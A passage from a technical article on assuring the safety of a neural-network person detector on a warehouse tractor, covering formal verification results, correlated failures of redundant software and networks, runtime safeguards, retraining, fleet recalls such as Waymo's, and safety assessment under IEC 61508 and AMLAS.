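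Most of the leading tools calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one neuron computes 2x, another computes x + 0.25, and the network reports a person if the first minus the second is positive. The first neuron lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.65 and 0.85. The difference therefore lies between −0.05 and 0.55, so the tool can't prove that it is positive. These bounds are too loose because the tool calculates them as if the two neurons could vary independently, although both depend on the same x. If the tool splits the range at 0.5 and repeats the calculation, the difference lies between 0.05 and 0.35 in the lower half and between 0.15 and 0.45 in the upper half. It is positive in both, which completes the proof. Larger networks may need an enormous number of splits, so tools often run out of time.

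Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list seven tools. There were thirteen a year later, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For each problem, a tool can prove the property, find a counterexample or give up. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. Five sets of problems show the range:

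| Problem set | Network | Property | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance, about 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Correct kind of turn advice throughout a stated region | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG16 | Image classifier, 138 million parameters | Same class after small pixel changes | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO | Object detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still marks the object | 72 | 66 | 0 |
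| Traffic signs | Classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, mostly limited to the values 1 and −1 | Same class after small pixel changes | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| MetaRoom | Classifiers with 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Same class after a tiny camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, some of which allowed only a few pixels to change, but it proved none for the much smaller traffic sign classifiers. The best of those classifiers was right on 96 per cent of ordinary German test images, so high accuracy did not make it robust.

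The YOLO result is the closest to the tractor's case, but the detector is a cut-down version that its developers trained to resist such changes. Its images are also only 52 pixels wide. Shrinking a 1,000-pixel-wide image to that width would leave the half-hidden person, who was 34 pixels tall at 7 metres, less than 2 pixels tall.

Training a network so that tools can verify it often makes it less accurate. Another set of problems in the competition uses classifiers trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of them classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and a tool could prove that the answer would stay correct for 66.0 per cent of the images if each pixel value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A developer who chose a network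 because it was easier to verify might get one that misses more people.

A proof of local robustness could help with camera noise on the tractor. If the noise never changes a pixel by more than 2 steps and the network detects a person in one image, a proof for that image rules out noise alone causing a miss in the next. But if the person moves sideways by one pixel, some pixel values at the edge of an orange vest against a dark shelf may change by 150 steps, far outside the set that the proof covers. The camera movements in MetaRoom are also small, and one example in the benchmark's description is a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

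The developers would like to prove the much broader claim that the network detects every person in every image from the operating domain. A verification tool would need a mathematical description of all such images, and developers who could write one would have little need for a neural network. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can specify physically meaningful input regions. For cameras, *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) describes formal verification as limited to local robustness and says that the black-box nature of networks prevents global guarantees of correctness.

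One way around this is to have another network generate the images. In the competition's cGAN problems, a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network uses the image to estimate that distance. A tool can then check the estimate over a range of distances. The winning tool proved 8 of these 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these resemble what a real camera records.

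Local robustness also does not establish whether the original answer was right. If the network misses the kneeling mechanic in one image, a tool may prove that it misses him in every slightly altered copy. The developers should therefore report how many labelled people the network detects and provably keeps detecting, not just the share of robust answers.

The proofs depend on the correctness of the tools that produce them. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, mostly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The winner gave one, on a set of problems built with hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. On another set, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner claimed proofs for 123. Its suppliers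 had removed most of the problems with counterexamples from that set, and they warn that it may not expose faulty tools. Under IEC 61508, a verifier is a T2 tool, and its users need evidence that it works.

Verification can also miss rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them. Rounding can change an answer that is very close to the decision threshold. If the developers verify the original network but install a version with 8-bit weights, their proof does not cover the network on the tractor. They need a tool that supports the quantised network and its arithmetic, or a separate proof that the outputs of the two versions never differ by more than a stated amount.

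## Containing the faults that remain, and changing the network after release

The tractor's developers can't run three million independent encounters before release, and no proof covers every image the camera might record. They therefore have to assume that the installed network will still miss some people. Something else on the tractor must then stop it or keep it slow. The developers will also want to change the network after release, and a new version can have faults that the old one did not.

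### Two copies, or two different networks

A second computer running the same network protects the tractor against a broken chip, but if one copy misses a kneeling mechanic, the other will too. Both of Ariane 5's inertial reference units shut down because they ran the same software. Duplicating hardware improves reliability because parts that wear out fail independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the same conclusion does not immediately follow for software.

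A second network with different weights will miss partly different people. If each network misses a share p of the people it should detect, the share that both miss is

p² + r p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the networks fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two networks that each miss 1 per cent:

| Correlation r | Missed by both (%) | Improvement over one network |
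|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 3 times |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the number of people whom both networks miss. Using more accurate networks does not solve the problem, because the formula is close to rp when p is small. At a correlation of 0.3, a second network reduces the misses by a factor of about three, whether each network misses one person in a hundred or one in a million.

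### What happened when 27 programmers worked separately

Engineers had hoped that if separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this technique, called N-version programming, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

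The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 inputs on which more than one program failed. There were actually 1,255 such inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed together.

The value of a second program depended heavily on which two were paired. Program 8 failed 323 times and program 20 failed 936 times. Program 20 failed on every input where program 8 failed, so using it as a backup for program 8 would have gained nothing. Programs 6 and 14 each failed more than 1,100 times but only three times together, which is close to the number expected if their failures were independent.

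The programmers had made similar mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems shared several faults with the rest.

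The experiment covered one small application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. A failure meant an error in any of 241 outputs, so two programs that failed together did not necessarily make the same wrong launch decision. Knight and Leveson conclude only that diversity may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that interest in the technique has returned because language models write code so cheaply. The extra versions are only useful as backups if they fail on different inputs, and a single language model may well repeat its mistakes from one version to the next.

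Uneven difficulty would affect neural networks in the same way. Suppose 2 per cent of the people encountered are hard to detect, such as those kneeling in dim aisles, and each of two networks misses half of them and nobody else. Each network then misses 1 per cent of people overall. Even if chance alone decides which hard cases each network misses, both networks miss the same quarter of the hard cases on average, or 0.5 per cent of all people. The correlation between their misses is about 0.5, although neither network influenced the other.

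D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 classifiers with different random seeds, and their results give a rough measure of how strongly the errors of such networks are correlated. On average, each classifier got 24.1 per cent of the ordinary images wrong, and a pair disagreed on 16 per cent. A pair always disagrees when exactly one of the two is right, so this happens on at most 16 per cent of the images. Both must therefore be wrong on at least 16.1 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent if their errors were independent. This implies a correlation of at least 0.56 between their errors. Wrong labels in the test set would inflate this figure, because two classifiers that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. Networks with different designs and training data may also share fewer errors.

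The tractor's developers can use their own encounters to measure how many people both networks miss. If two networks each miss 100 people out of 10,000, the expected number missed by both is one when the misses are independent and about 31 when their correlation is 0.3.

### Safeguards for the tractor

The developers have at least five ways to limit the harm from a missed person:

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | False stops | What must carry the SIL |
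|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner that can apply the brakes | Anything solid at the height of its beam | Bodies above the beam | Many, for boxes, loose film and racking | The scanner and its brake circuit |
| Limits on speed and area | No misses, but fewer people are in danger | People who enter a closed aisle | None, though work is slower | The speed limiter and gate switches |
| Plausibility check on the network's output | People whom the network detects and then loses | People it never detects | Few, if the rule suits the network | The network as well as the check |
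| Second network with another sensor | Misses caused by glare or darkness | Gaps common to both sets of training data | Roughly the sum of both networks' | Both networks |
| Detector for unfamiliar inputs | A cracked lens, fog, a new building | An unusual pose in a familiar aisle | Frequent at a strict threshold | Still the network |

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane near the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. It has no trained components, and manufacturers sell scanners already certified to SIL 2. The kneeling mechanic's legs cross the plane, so the scanner detects him as easily as it would a crate. If its signal goes straight to the brake relay, no output from the network can keep the tractor moving.

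*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes an external monitor of this kind as one of the most popular measures in functional safety. If the monitor and the trained component are sufficiently independent, the monitor takes over the SIL and developers can treat the component as not safety-related. The tractor's developers would have to look for anything that could disable both, such as a shared power supply, and for ways one could disable the other. Under TR 5469, the network would then move from usage level A1 to C, because it would still influence how often the scanner has to act.

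The tractor needs the network as well as the scanner. The scanner can miss someone who leans into the path from behind a pallet, because both feet may be outside its field while their head and chest are in front of the tractor. It also can't distinguish a person from a box. Its field would have to be 7 metres long to protect someone walking towards the tractor, and at many bends a field that long would contain racking and stop the tractor.

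The network's remaining task is much easier to test. Suppose there is one encounter an hour and one person in 1,000 is invisible to the scanner (invented figures). If the developers give the whole SIL 2 limit to these people, the network may miss

10⁻⁶ failures an hour ÷ 0.001 such encounters an hour = 10⁻³ of them

About 3,000 encounters without a miss would support that claim at 95 per cent confidence. Every test encounter has to be one that the scanner cannot detect, so this calculation doesn't assume that scanner and network fail independently. The developers still have to justify the figure of one in 1,000 and find thousands of ways to stage a person leaning out from behind a pallet.

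Slowing the tractor from 2 metres a second to 1 reduces the distance at which the network has to detect a walking person from 7 metres to 3.4. With the same reaction time and braking, the slower tractor stops in 1 metre and 1.5 seconds, and a person walks 2.4 metres in that time. If only the top 30 centimetres of a person is visible, that part is about 71 pixels tall in the image at 3.4 metres, compared with 34 at 7 metres. A scanner field of 3.4 metres also fits into far more aisles than one of 7 metres.

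Closing an aisle to pedestrians instead reduces the number of demands, which relaxes the network's target. Both limits reduce working time. They also depend on enforcement, so a painted line and a memo to staff would be a weak basis for a SIL 2 claim.

A **plausibility check** is a conventional program that looks for sequences of outputs that make no physical sense, such as a person who vanishes in the middle of an aisle. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built such a check for a network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Once the network classified an object as a pedestrian within 30 metres, it had to detect that object with a certainty above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of the images for as long as the object stayed within that range.

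In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed to meet the requirement 31 times, and the check caught 29 of those failures. In one run, low sun blinded the camera and the network lost a pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The check caught this because the network had already been tracking the person. The check used less than 0.1 per cent of the network's computing time.

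The figure of 29 out of 31 should be read with caution because Yang and Wang used the same rule to define failures and to detect them. The check can start only after the network has classified something as a pedestrian. In both missed cases, the network had labelled the person as another kind of object, such as a statue. As a remedy, they propose a rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. A simulator can evaluate that rule because it stores what every object really is, but nothing on a real tractor can supply that information. Neither rule would catch the network's failure to mark the mechanic at all.

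Yang and Wang saw no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs and calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is at most 3.6 per cent. If each run corresponded to one encounter on the tractor, and the tractor had ten encounters an hour, a rate of 3.6 per cent would mean an unnecessary stop about every three hours. The test was too small to rule out that rate. Staff who face several needless stops in every shift may eventually look for a way to switch the check off.

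Morikawa and Matsubara describe two kinds of diversity between networks. The networks can use different inputs, such as a camera and a radar, or they can differ in model, training data and development team. A second network that uses a thermal camera would help in a dark aisle. But if the same coverage table guided both data sets and omitted kneeling people, both networks may miss a kneeling mechanic.

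How the developers combine the outputs matters as much. If the tractor stops when either network reports a person, it misses fewer people, but its false stops are roughly the sum of the two networks' false stops. If it stops only when both networks report a person, it makes fewer false stops but misses more people than it would with one network. For example, if each network misses 1 per cent of people and the misses have a correlation of 0.3, the pair misses about 1.7 per cent.

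Morikawa and Matsubara also suggest that three or more networks might need no further safety measures, because ISO 26262 treats three simultaneous independent hardware faults as safe. Knight and Leveson's data give a reason to doubt this, since at least three programs failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one such input would be expected if the programs failed independently. IEC 61508 more modestly allows two sufficiently independent elements at SC 1 to count as SC 2. Developers who apply this rule to two networks would have to show that the networks are sufficiently independent, and would still have to use the SC 1 methods for each.

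The detector for unfamiliar inputs estimates how much an image differs from the training data, and slows or stops the tractor when the difference is too large. The threshold is hard to set. A camera that records ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary image in 1,000 raises 36 false alarms an hour. The developers can make the detector wait for several flags in a row before it acts, but it will then react later to images that really are unfamiliar.

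A detector of unfamiliar inputs may not flag the image of the kneeling mechanic, because most of its pixels show an aisle that appears thousands of times in the training data. Yang and Wang point out that such detectors depend on the model and the data set and give no firm guarantees. They are useful for detecting when the tractor has left its operating domain, but a developer who assigned the SIL to one would have to justify a second trained or statistical component, with all the difficulties of the first.

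The most convincing combination is a slower tractor and a scanner that can brake it on its own. The other three measures still reduce risk, especially for people above the scanner's beam.

### Retraining the network

Suppose the scanner stops the tractor in front of the mechanic, and the recording shows that the network never marked him. The developers want to add 5,000 images of kneeling people and train again. Under IEC 61508 this is a modification, so they begin with an impact analysis.

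For the conventional program, the analysis can be precise. If an engineer raises the braking distance from 7 metres to 8, a search finds every line of code that uses the number, and the rest of the program stays the same. Retraining a network can change nearly any answer, because the same weights contribute to nearly all of them. Braband and Schäbe compare training with fitting a line. The points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on the line y = x. If someone adds the point (4, 0), the best-fitting line becomes y = 0.8 + 0.2x, so a new point at x = 4 raises the prediction at x = 0 from 0 to 0.8. A network is much more flexible than a straight line, so the effects elsewhere are usually smaller, but nothing confines the effects of retraining to kneeling people.

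Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that a fine-grained impact analysis of retraining is impossible, and that developers must revalidate the whole system each time. Impact analysis is still worth doing for everything around the network. If the new version typically gives a certainty of 0.75 for people to whom the old one gave 0.9, a plausibility check with a threshold of 0.8 will keep stopping the tractor. Any robustness proofs and the comparison with the converted network apply only to the old weights.

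Next comes regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work. The results might look like this (invented figures):

| Group | Share of encounters | Missed by old network (%) | Missed by new network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 1 in 500 | 20 | 4 |
| Half hidden | 1 in 50 | 2 | 5 |
| Everyone else | the rest | 0.01 | 0.01 |

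The new network misses a fifth as many kneeling people as the old one, which was the developers' aim. But it misses more half-hidden people, who are ten times as common, so the overall miss rate in service has risen from about 9 to about 12 in 10,000. A team that tested the network only on kneeling people would not have seen this increase and would have released a more dangerous tractor.

The team also needs enough encounters in every group to notice such a change. With 100 half-hidden people, the old network would miss about two and the new one about five, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000, they would miss about 20 and 50, which is much less likely to be chance. As with any retrained network, the test also needs new encounters, especially ones with kneeling people.

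The assessor then decides whether the earlier safety claims still hold, and can treat the old network's operating hours as only limited evidence for the new version. Even an approved version should go to a few vehicles first. Suppose it has a fault that causes one dangerous event per 1,000 tractor-hours, and each tractor runs 80 hours a week. A trial with ten tractors would produce about one event in the first nine days, while a release to 1,000 tractors at once would produce about 80 in the first week. The developers should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall, along with its thresholds.

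### Noticing that the warehouse has changed

A network can become less safe if its environment changes, even when its weights stay the same. Braband and Schäbe require the training environment to be typical of the system's use, "including all the changes in the environment", and suggest that developers may need safety rules about where the system can operate. To detect changes that nobody foresaw, the manufacturer needs drift monitoring, which means regularly comparing conditions in service with those in the training and test data.

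Some comparisons, such as the brightness of the images or the number of people the network detects in an hour, are easy to automate, but others need a human reviewer. Suppose a reviewer tags the pose in 1,000 randomly chosen encounters a month. If one person in 500 is kneeling, the reviewer should find about two. If the customer moves a repair bench into the aisle and the reviewer then finds 12, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The network's misses per hour will have risen with the number of kneeling people, even if its test results are as good as before.

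The network's own output is a poor guide to this kind of drift. If the network misses kneeling people, its count of detected people hardly changes when more of them appear. The scanner is a better guide. Whenever it stops the tractor for something the network did not mark, the vehicle can save the images from the preceding seconds, and a reviewer can sort the people from the boxes. This finds misses without an annotator or second camera having to notice them first, but it does not find people who are above the scanner's beam.

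Yang and Wang propose a similar loop that stores the input, the wrong output and the rule that the output broke. Engineers can use these records to retrain the network, correct a rule or choose a better response. The developers should go back to the hazard analysis first, although retraining is the most tempting option because it needs no discussion with the customer. They may find that nobody considered repairs in the aisle, in which case the operating domain, the requirements, the coverage table and the tests all need the same correction. If every document already covered kneeling, the problem arose at a later stage, perhaps in the labels or the training.

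### One fault in a whole fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs the same software on many cars, and its recalls document faults that the cars share. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the software may have incorrectly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and nobody was hurt.

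Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, but its rarity is little evidence of what happens when a car does meet a truck towed in this way. A second car does not protect against a fault that it shares with the first. Shared software also allows the same correction to be applied to every car. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that the entire fleet was updated between 20 December and 12 January. Neither document mentions a neural network, so the collisions are evidence about shared software in general.

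A software change led to Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars did stop or slow down, but some then drove on while the stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a feature to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as being in the bus's way and made it drive on.

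An impact analysis limited to the prediction software could have missed this, because the problem arose in an unchanged feature. Waymo again does not say whether a trained network was involved. The tractor's conventional program could have the same fault if a rule for clearing blocked aisles were able to release a stop triggered by the person detector.

Field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the correction reached all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA opened its investigation in October and inferred from one incident and the fleet's mileage that earlier incidents were likely. That inference is sensible for a systematic fault, but only miles driven since the faulty release are relevant, and the fleet's 100 million miles by July all came before it. At the two million miles a week NHTSA reported, the cars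 drove roughly 12 million miles between the first known event and the first corrected vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The incidents continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had stopped the car correctly, but the remote assistant, the safeguard for uncertain cases, gave the wrong answer. If the tractor's manufacturer lets a remote operator release a stop, that operator becomes part of the safety function.

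The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The January case is a reason not to assume that the original fault survived, since the same outcome can have several causes. A manufacturer can therefore remove a fault completely and still have the hazard.

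Waymo went through a similar sequence with closed motorway lanes. In April 2026 it reviewed six events in which its cars had driven past closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix, and restricted motorway driving until it had added countermeasures. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes around San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that the software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes and halted motorway driving across the country after California barred its cars from the state's motorways.

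Waymo could only restrict where its cars drove until it understood the cause. It also limited driving because its software might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. NHTSA lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy. The tractor's manufacturer should have equivalent limits ready, such as a lower speed it can impose on every vehicle the same day.

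When an event goes back to the analysis, the wording of the hazard also affects which cases the entry covers. If the tractor's team writes "network misses a mechanic who kneels beside a trolley", 5,000 new images may be enough to close the entry. If the team writes "tractor does not stop for a person near the floor", the entry also covers a cleaner reaching under a shelf and an operator who releases the brakes too early.

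## Judging whether the procedures have worked

Before the manufacturer sells the tractor, someone who did not build it has to decide whether to believe the developers. This is called a functional safety assessment in IEC 61508, and the assessor must be more independent at higher SILs. Another person may be enough at SIL 1. At SIL 2 the assessor can be an independent person or an independent department, and unfamiliar technology is a reason to choose the department. SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. The assessor then recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

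The National Academies list eight steps for the assessment to cover, from hazard analysis to maintenance and documentation. No assessor can redo all that work, so most trace samples through it. For the tractor, an assessor might pick the hazard of hitting someone who is kneeling, then ask for the requirement that covers it, the images that meet the requirement, the test and the result. If the test report combines the results for all poses, the assessor can't trace the hazard to a result for kneeling people. The assessor also checks whether the people who did the work were competent and why they left out any highly recommended techniques.

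None of this measures how often the tractor will fail to detect someone, and a test that could measure it would take years. The assessor therefore infers that developers who follow the procedures for a given level leave few enough dangerous faults for that level.

### From good procedure to few faults

This inference is standard practice for ordinary software. According to *Software Safety Arguments* (Weaver, McDermid and Kelly), developers show that software is fit for use "primarily by appeal to the standards", supported by testing and other evidence. In *Software Safety* (2001), McDermid examines how well founded this practice is, and in particular whether there is evidence that risk varies with the level of rigour.

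Without that evidence, it is also hard to decide when developers have done enough. British safety law requires them to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the cost of a further measure against the risk it removes. If a second round of labelling costs £50,000, somebody has to estimate how many injuries it will prevent. McDermid concludes that neither process evidence nor product evidence readily solves this problem for software.

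Felix Redmill, a British safety consultant, criticised the use of SILs in a 2000 paper. A SIL is a target for a safety function, but people often treat it as a property of a product. They also assume that a team that followed the SIL 2 process has achieved the SIL 2 failure rate, even though nobody has measured the actual rate.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA addressed the question in a 2015 report on a workshop about how to assess standards. They write that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and that the experiment is unplanned if nobody collects the data.

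A planned experiment that measured failures in service would be hard to run. Suppose systems built to one standard average two dangerous failures per million hours and systems built to another average one (invented figures). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 24 million hours of operation under each standard. One well-known project instead counted the faults left in the code, which is much quicker.

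### The C-130J software

The UK Ministry of Defence had outside specialists use static analysis to examine the software on the C-130J, a Lockheed military transport aircraft, because it contained so many safety-critical software systems (Granville and Harrison, 1998). The developers were working to DO-178B, the civil aviation software standard of the time, which assigns Level A to software whose failure could be catastrophic and Level B to the next most serious kind. Andy German of QinetiQ, a defence research company, published results in 2003. Critics of the standard usually quote them as showing that Level A code had about as many anomalies as Level B code.

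This result would be striking if the analysts had examined finished software, but accounts differ on whether they did. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list of safety specialists, Chapman (2019) quotes Dewi Daniels, who helped carry out the analysis at Lloyd's Register. Daniels says QinetiQ's conclusions are flawed because time pressure forced the analysts to start before the code had been tested. Chapman asks whether that was true of the systems German compared. Daniels replies under the same heading that some of the software may have been through the full DO-178B process but most had not. In other accounts, the analysis took place after certification.

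The counts are hard to interpret too. They range from 4 anomalies per thousand lines, for the mission computer, to 500 for the worst program. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, another of Daniels's messages, the analysts used about seven categories, from faults that affected the safety of flight to spelling mistakes in documents. The program with 500 anomalies never flew. *Thorough Test Suite?* records that the engineer who judged compliance for the US aviation authority rejected it, and that the project bought a replacement from another supplier. The mission computer's 4 is not directly comparable with the one fault per thousand lines that a presentation by Adelard, a safety consultancy, quotes as "world class", because the anomaly count includes spelling mistakes as well as faults.

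Even with clean data, comparing Level A code with Level B code would have tested only a small part of the standard. DO-178B sets 66 objectives at Level A and 65 at Level B. The additional objective requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and Level A also demands more independent checking. If code at both levels had equally many faults, the extra effort at Level A might be wasted, but the 65 shared objectives could still be preventing many faults. A useful comparison would include code written without the standard. Amey, an engineer at Praxis, which owned a programming toolset used on the aircraft, acknowledged that the work "wasn't primarily a comparative study".

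The C-130J data therefore don't refute the inference from procedure to safety, although people often cite them for that. They don't support it either.

### The record in service

Defenders of the standards point out that software rarely causes airliners to crash. Black Duck, which sells analysis tools, makes the usual argument in its paper *Coverity risk mitigation for DO-178C* that airborne software has an admirable record and that DO-178 is one reason for it. The record is real, and it is better evidence than a count of anomalies because it concerns harm. If the procedures were useless, we would expect more accidents after decades of flying with software.

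It is hard to tell how much of airliners' safety is due to the standard. Black Duck gives equal credit to a shared culture of never compromising safety. Airliners also have trained pilots, duplicated equipment and investigators who publish what they find. A warehouse tractor built to the same standard might have none of these. Nearly every airliner's software went through all of the standard's procedures, so it is also unclear which of them matter.

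The record also provides the least evidence about mistakes made early in development. DO-178 starts from requirements that somebody else has allocated to the software. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software responded as designed to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A good record of turning requirements into code would therefore be no reason to trust a requirement that omits kneeling people.

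### What evidence exists for machine learning procedures

A comparable test for machine learning would compare how many misses networks make on new encounters when their developers followed a procedure and when they did not. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports no such comparison for AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learnt components. The paper cites applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and says that continuing evaluation will provide "qualitative insights". The applications suggest that teams can follow the method, but do not establish that following it makes networks safer. ISO/PAS 8800 dates only from 2024, so products developed under it have had little time to build up a record.

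Some individual techniques have better support. TrainCheck, for instance, caught most of the training errors its developers reproduced. But a procedure consists of dozens of techniques, and evidence that one of them works is only weak evidence that the whole procedure does.

Experiments on parts of the procedure should be easier than they were for aircraft software, because retraining a network costs far less than writing a flight control program twice. The tractor's manufacturer could have two groups label the same recordings, only one of them using reviewed instructions, and train ten networks on each set of labels. A third group would then record new encounters and count the networks' misses. This could show whether reviewing the instructions is worth the money, but not whether a hazard analysis had overlooked anybody.

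### Arguing from the product

Since following a procedure is weak evidence by itself, an assessor can ask for evidence about the tractor instead. Developers present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins and Kelly argue in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* that evidence can be judged sufficient only against an explicit claim. For example, a report of 10,000 passed tests may be ample evidence for the claim that the program never crashes but useless for the claim that the network detects people who are lying down.

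Many teams draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, and the developers break it into smaller claims until they can support each one with a piece of evidence. They attach assumptions and the operating domain to the claims that depend on them. Khlaaf argues that without a defined operating domain, a system has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks.

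AMLAS supplies ready-made argument diagrams for a machine-learnt component and says which documents should fill them. It has six stages. Paterson and colleagues illustrate them with a network that detects stop signs for a driverless car:

| Stage | What the developers must deliver | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component, and the safety requirements the component must meet | Detect stop signs in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres |
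| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and a check that they preserve the intent of stage 1 | A combined detection score of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Requirements for relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, three separate data sets, and a log of how the team made them | Remove German signs that do not apply on British roads, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
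| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and the developers' own test results | Choose the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results, any formal proofs, and reasons why the test data are sufficient | Find out how much fog the network tolerates |
| 6. Deployment | Assumptions about the hardware and environment, integration tests and plans for monitoring | Repeat the tests after converting the network for the car's computer |

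Each stage produces part of the argument, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For example, once an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer was in clinical use, its team noticed that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The design stages had missed this hazard, so the team went back to the hazard analysis.

An assessor should also question two parts of the stop-sign example. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a network could meet the 95 per cent requirement while completely missing one sign in twenty. The example also allows images from a different camera because that camera has identical resolution and comparable characteristics. The eye-disease experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is a reason to test that assumption. AMLAS requires developers to record such justifications but cannot ensure that they are sound.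 Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among their open questions.

### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can read

Manufacturers rarely publish safety cases, but the developers of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car, released its code, data and full safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group of Swedish companies and research institutes applied AMLAS to the system.

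SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network then decides from a camera image whether the object is a person. If so, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if it does. The team added this check because sudden braking for a traffic cone could be fatal, and the driver could do nothing about it. The tractor, by contrast, slows down when its detector finds an unfamiliar input.

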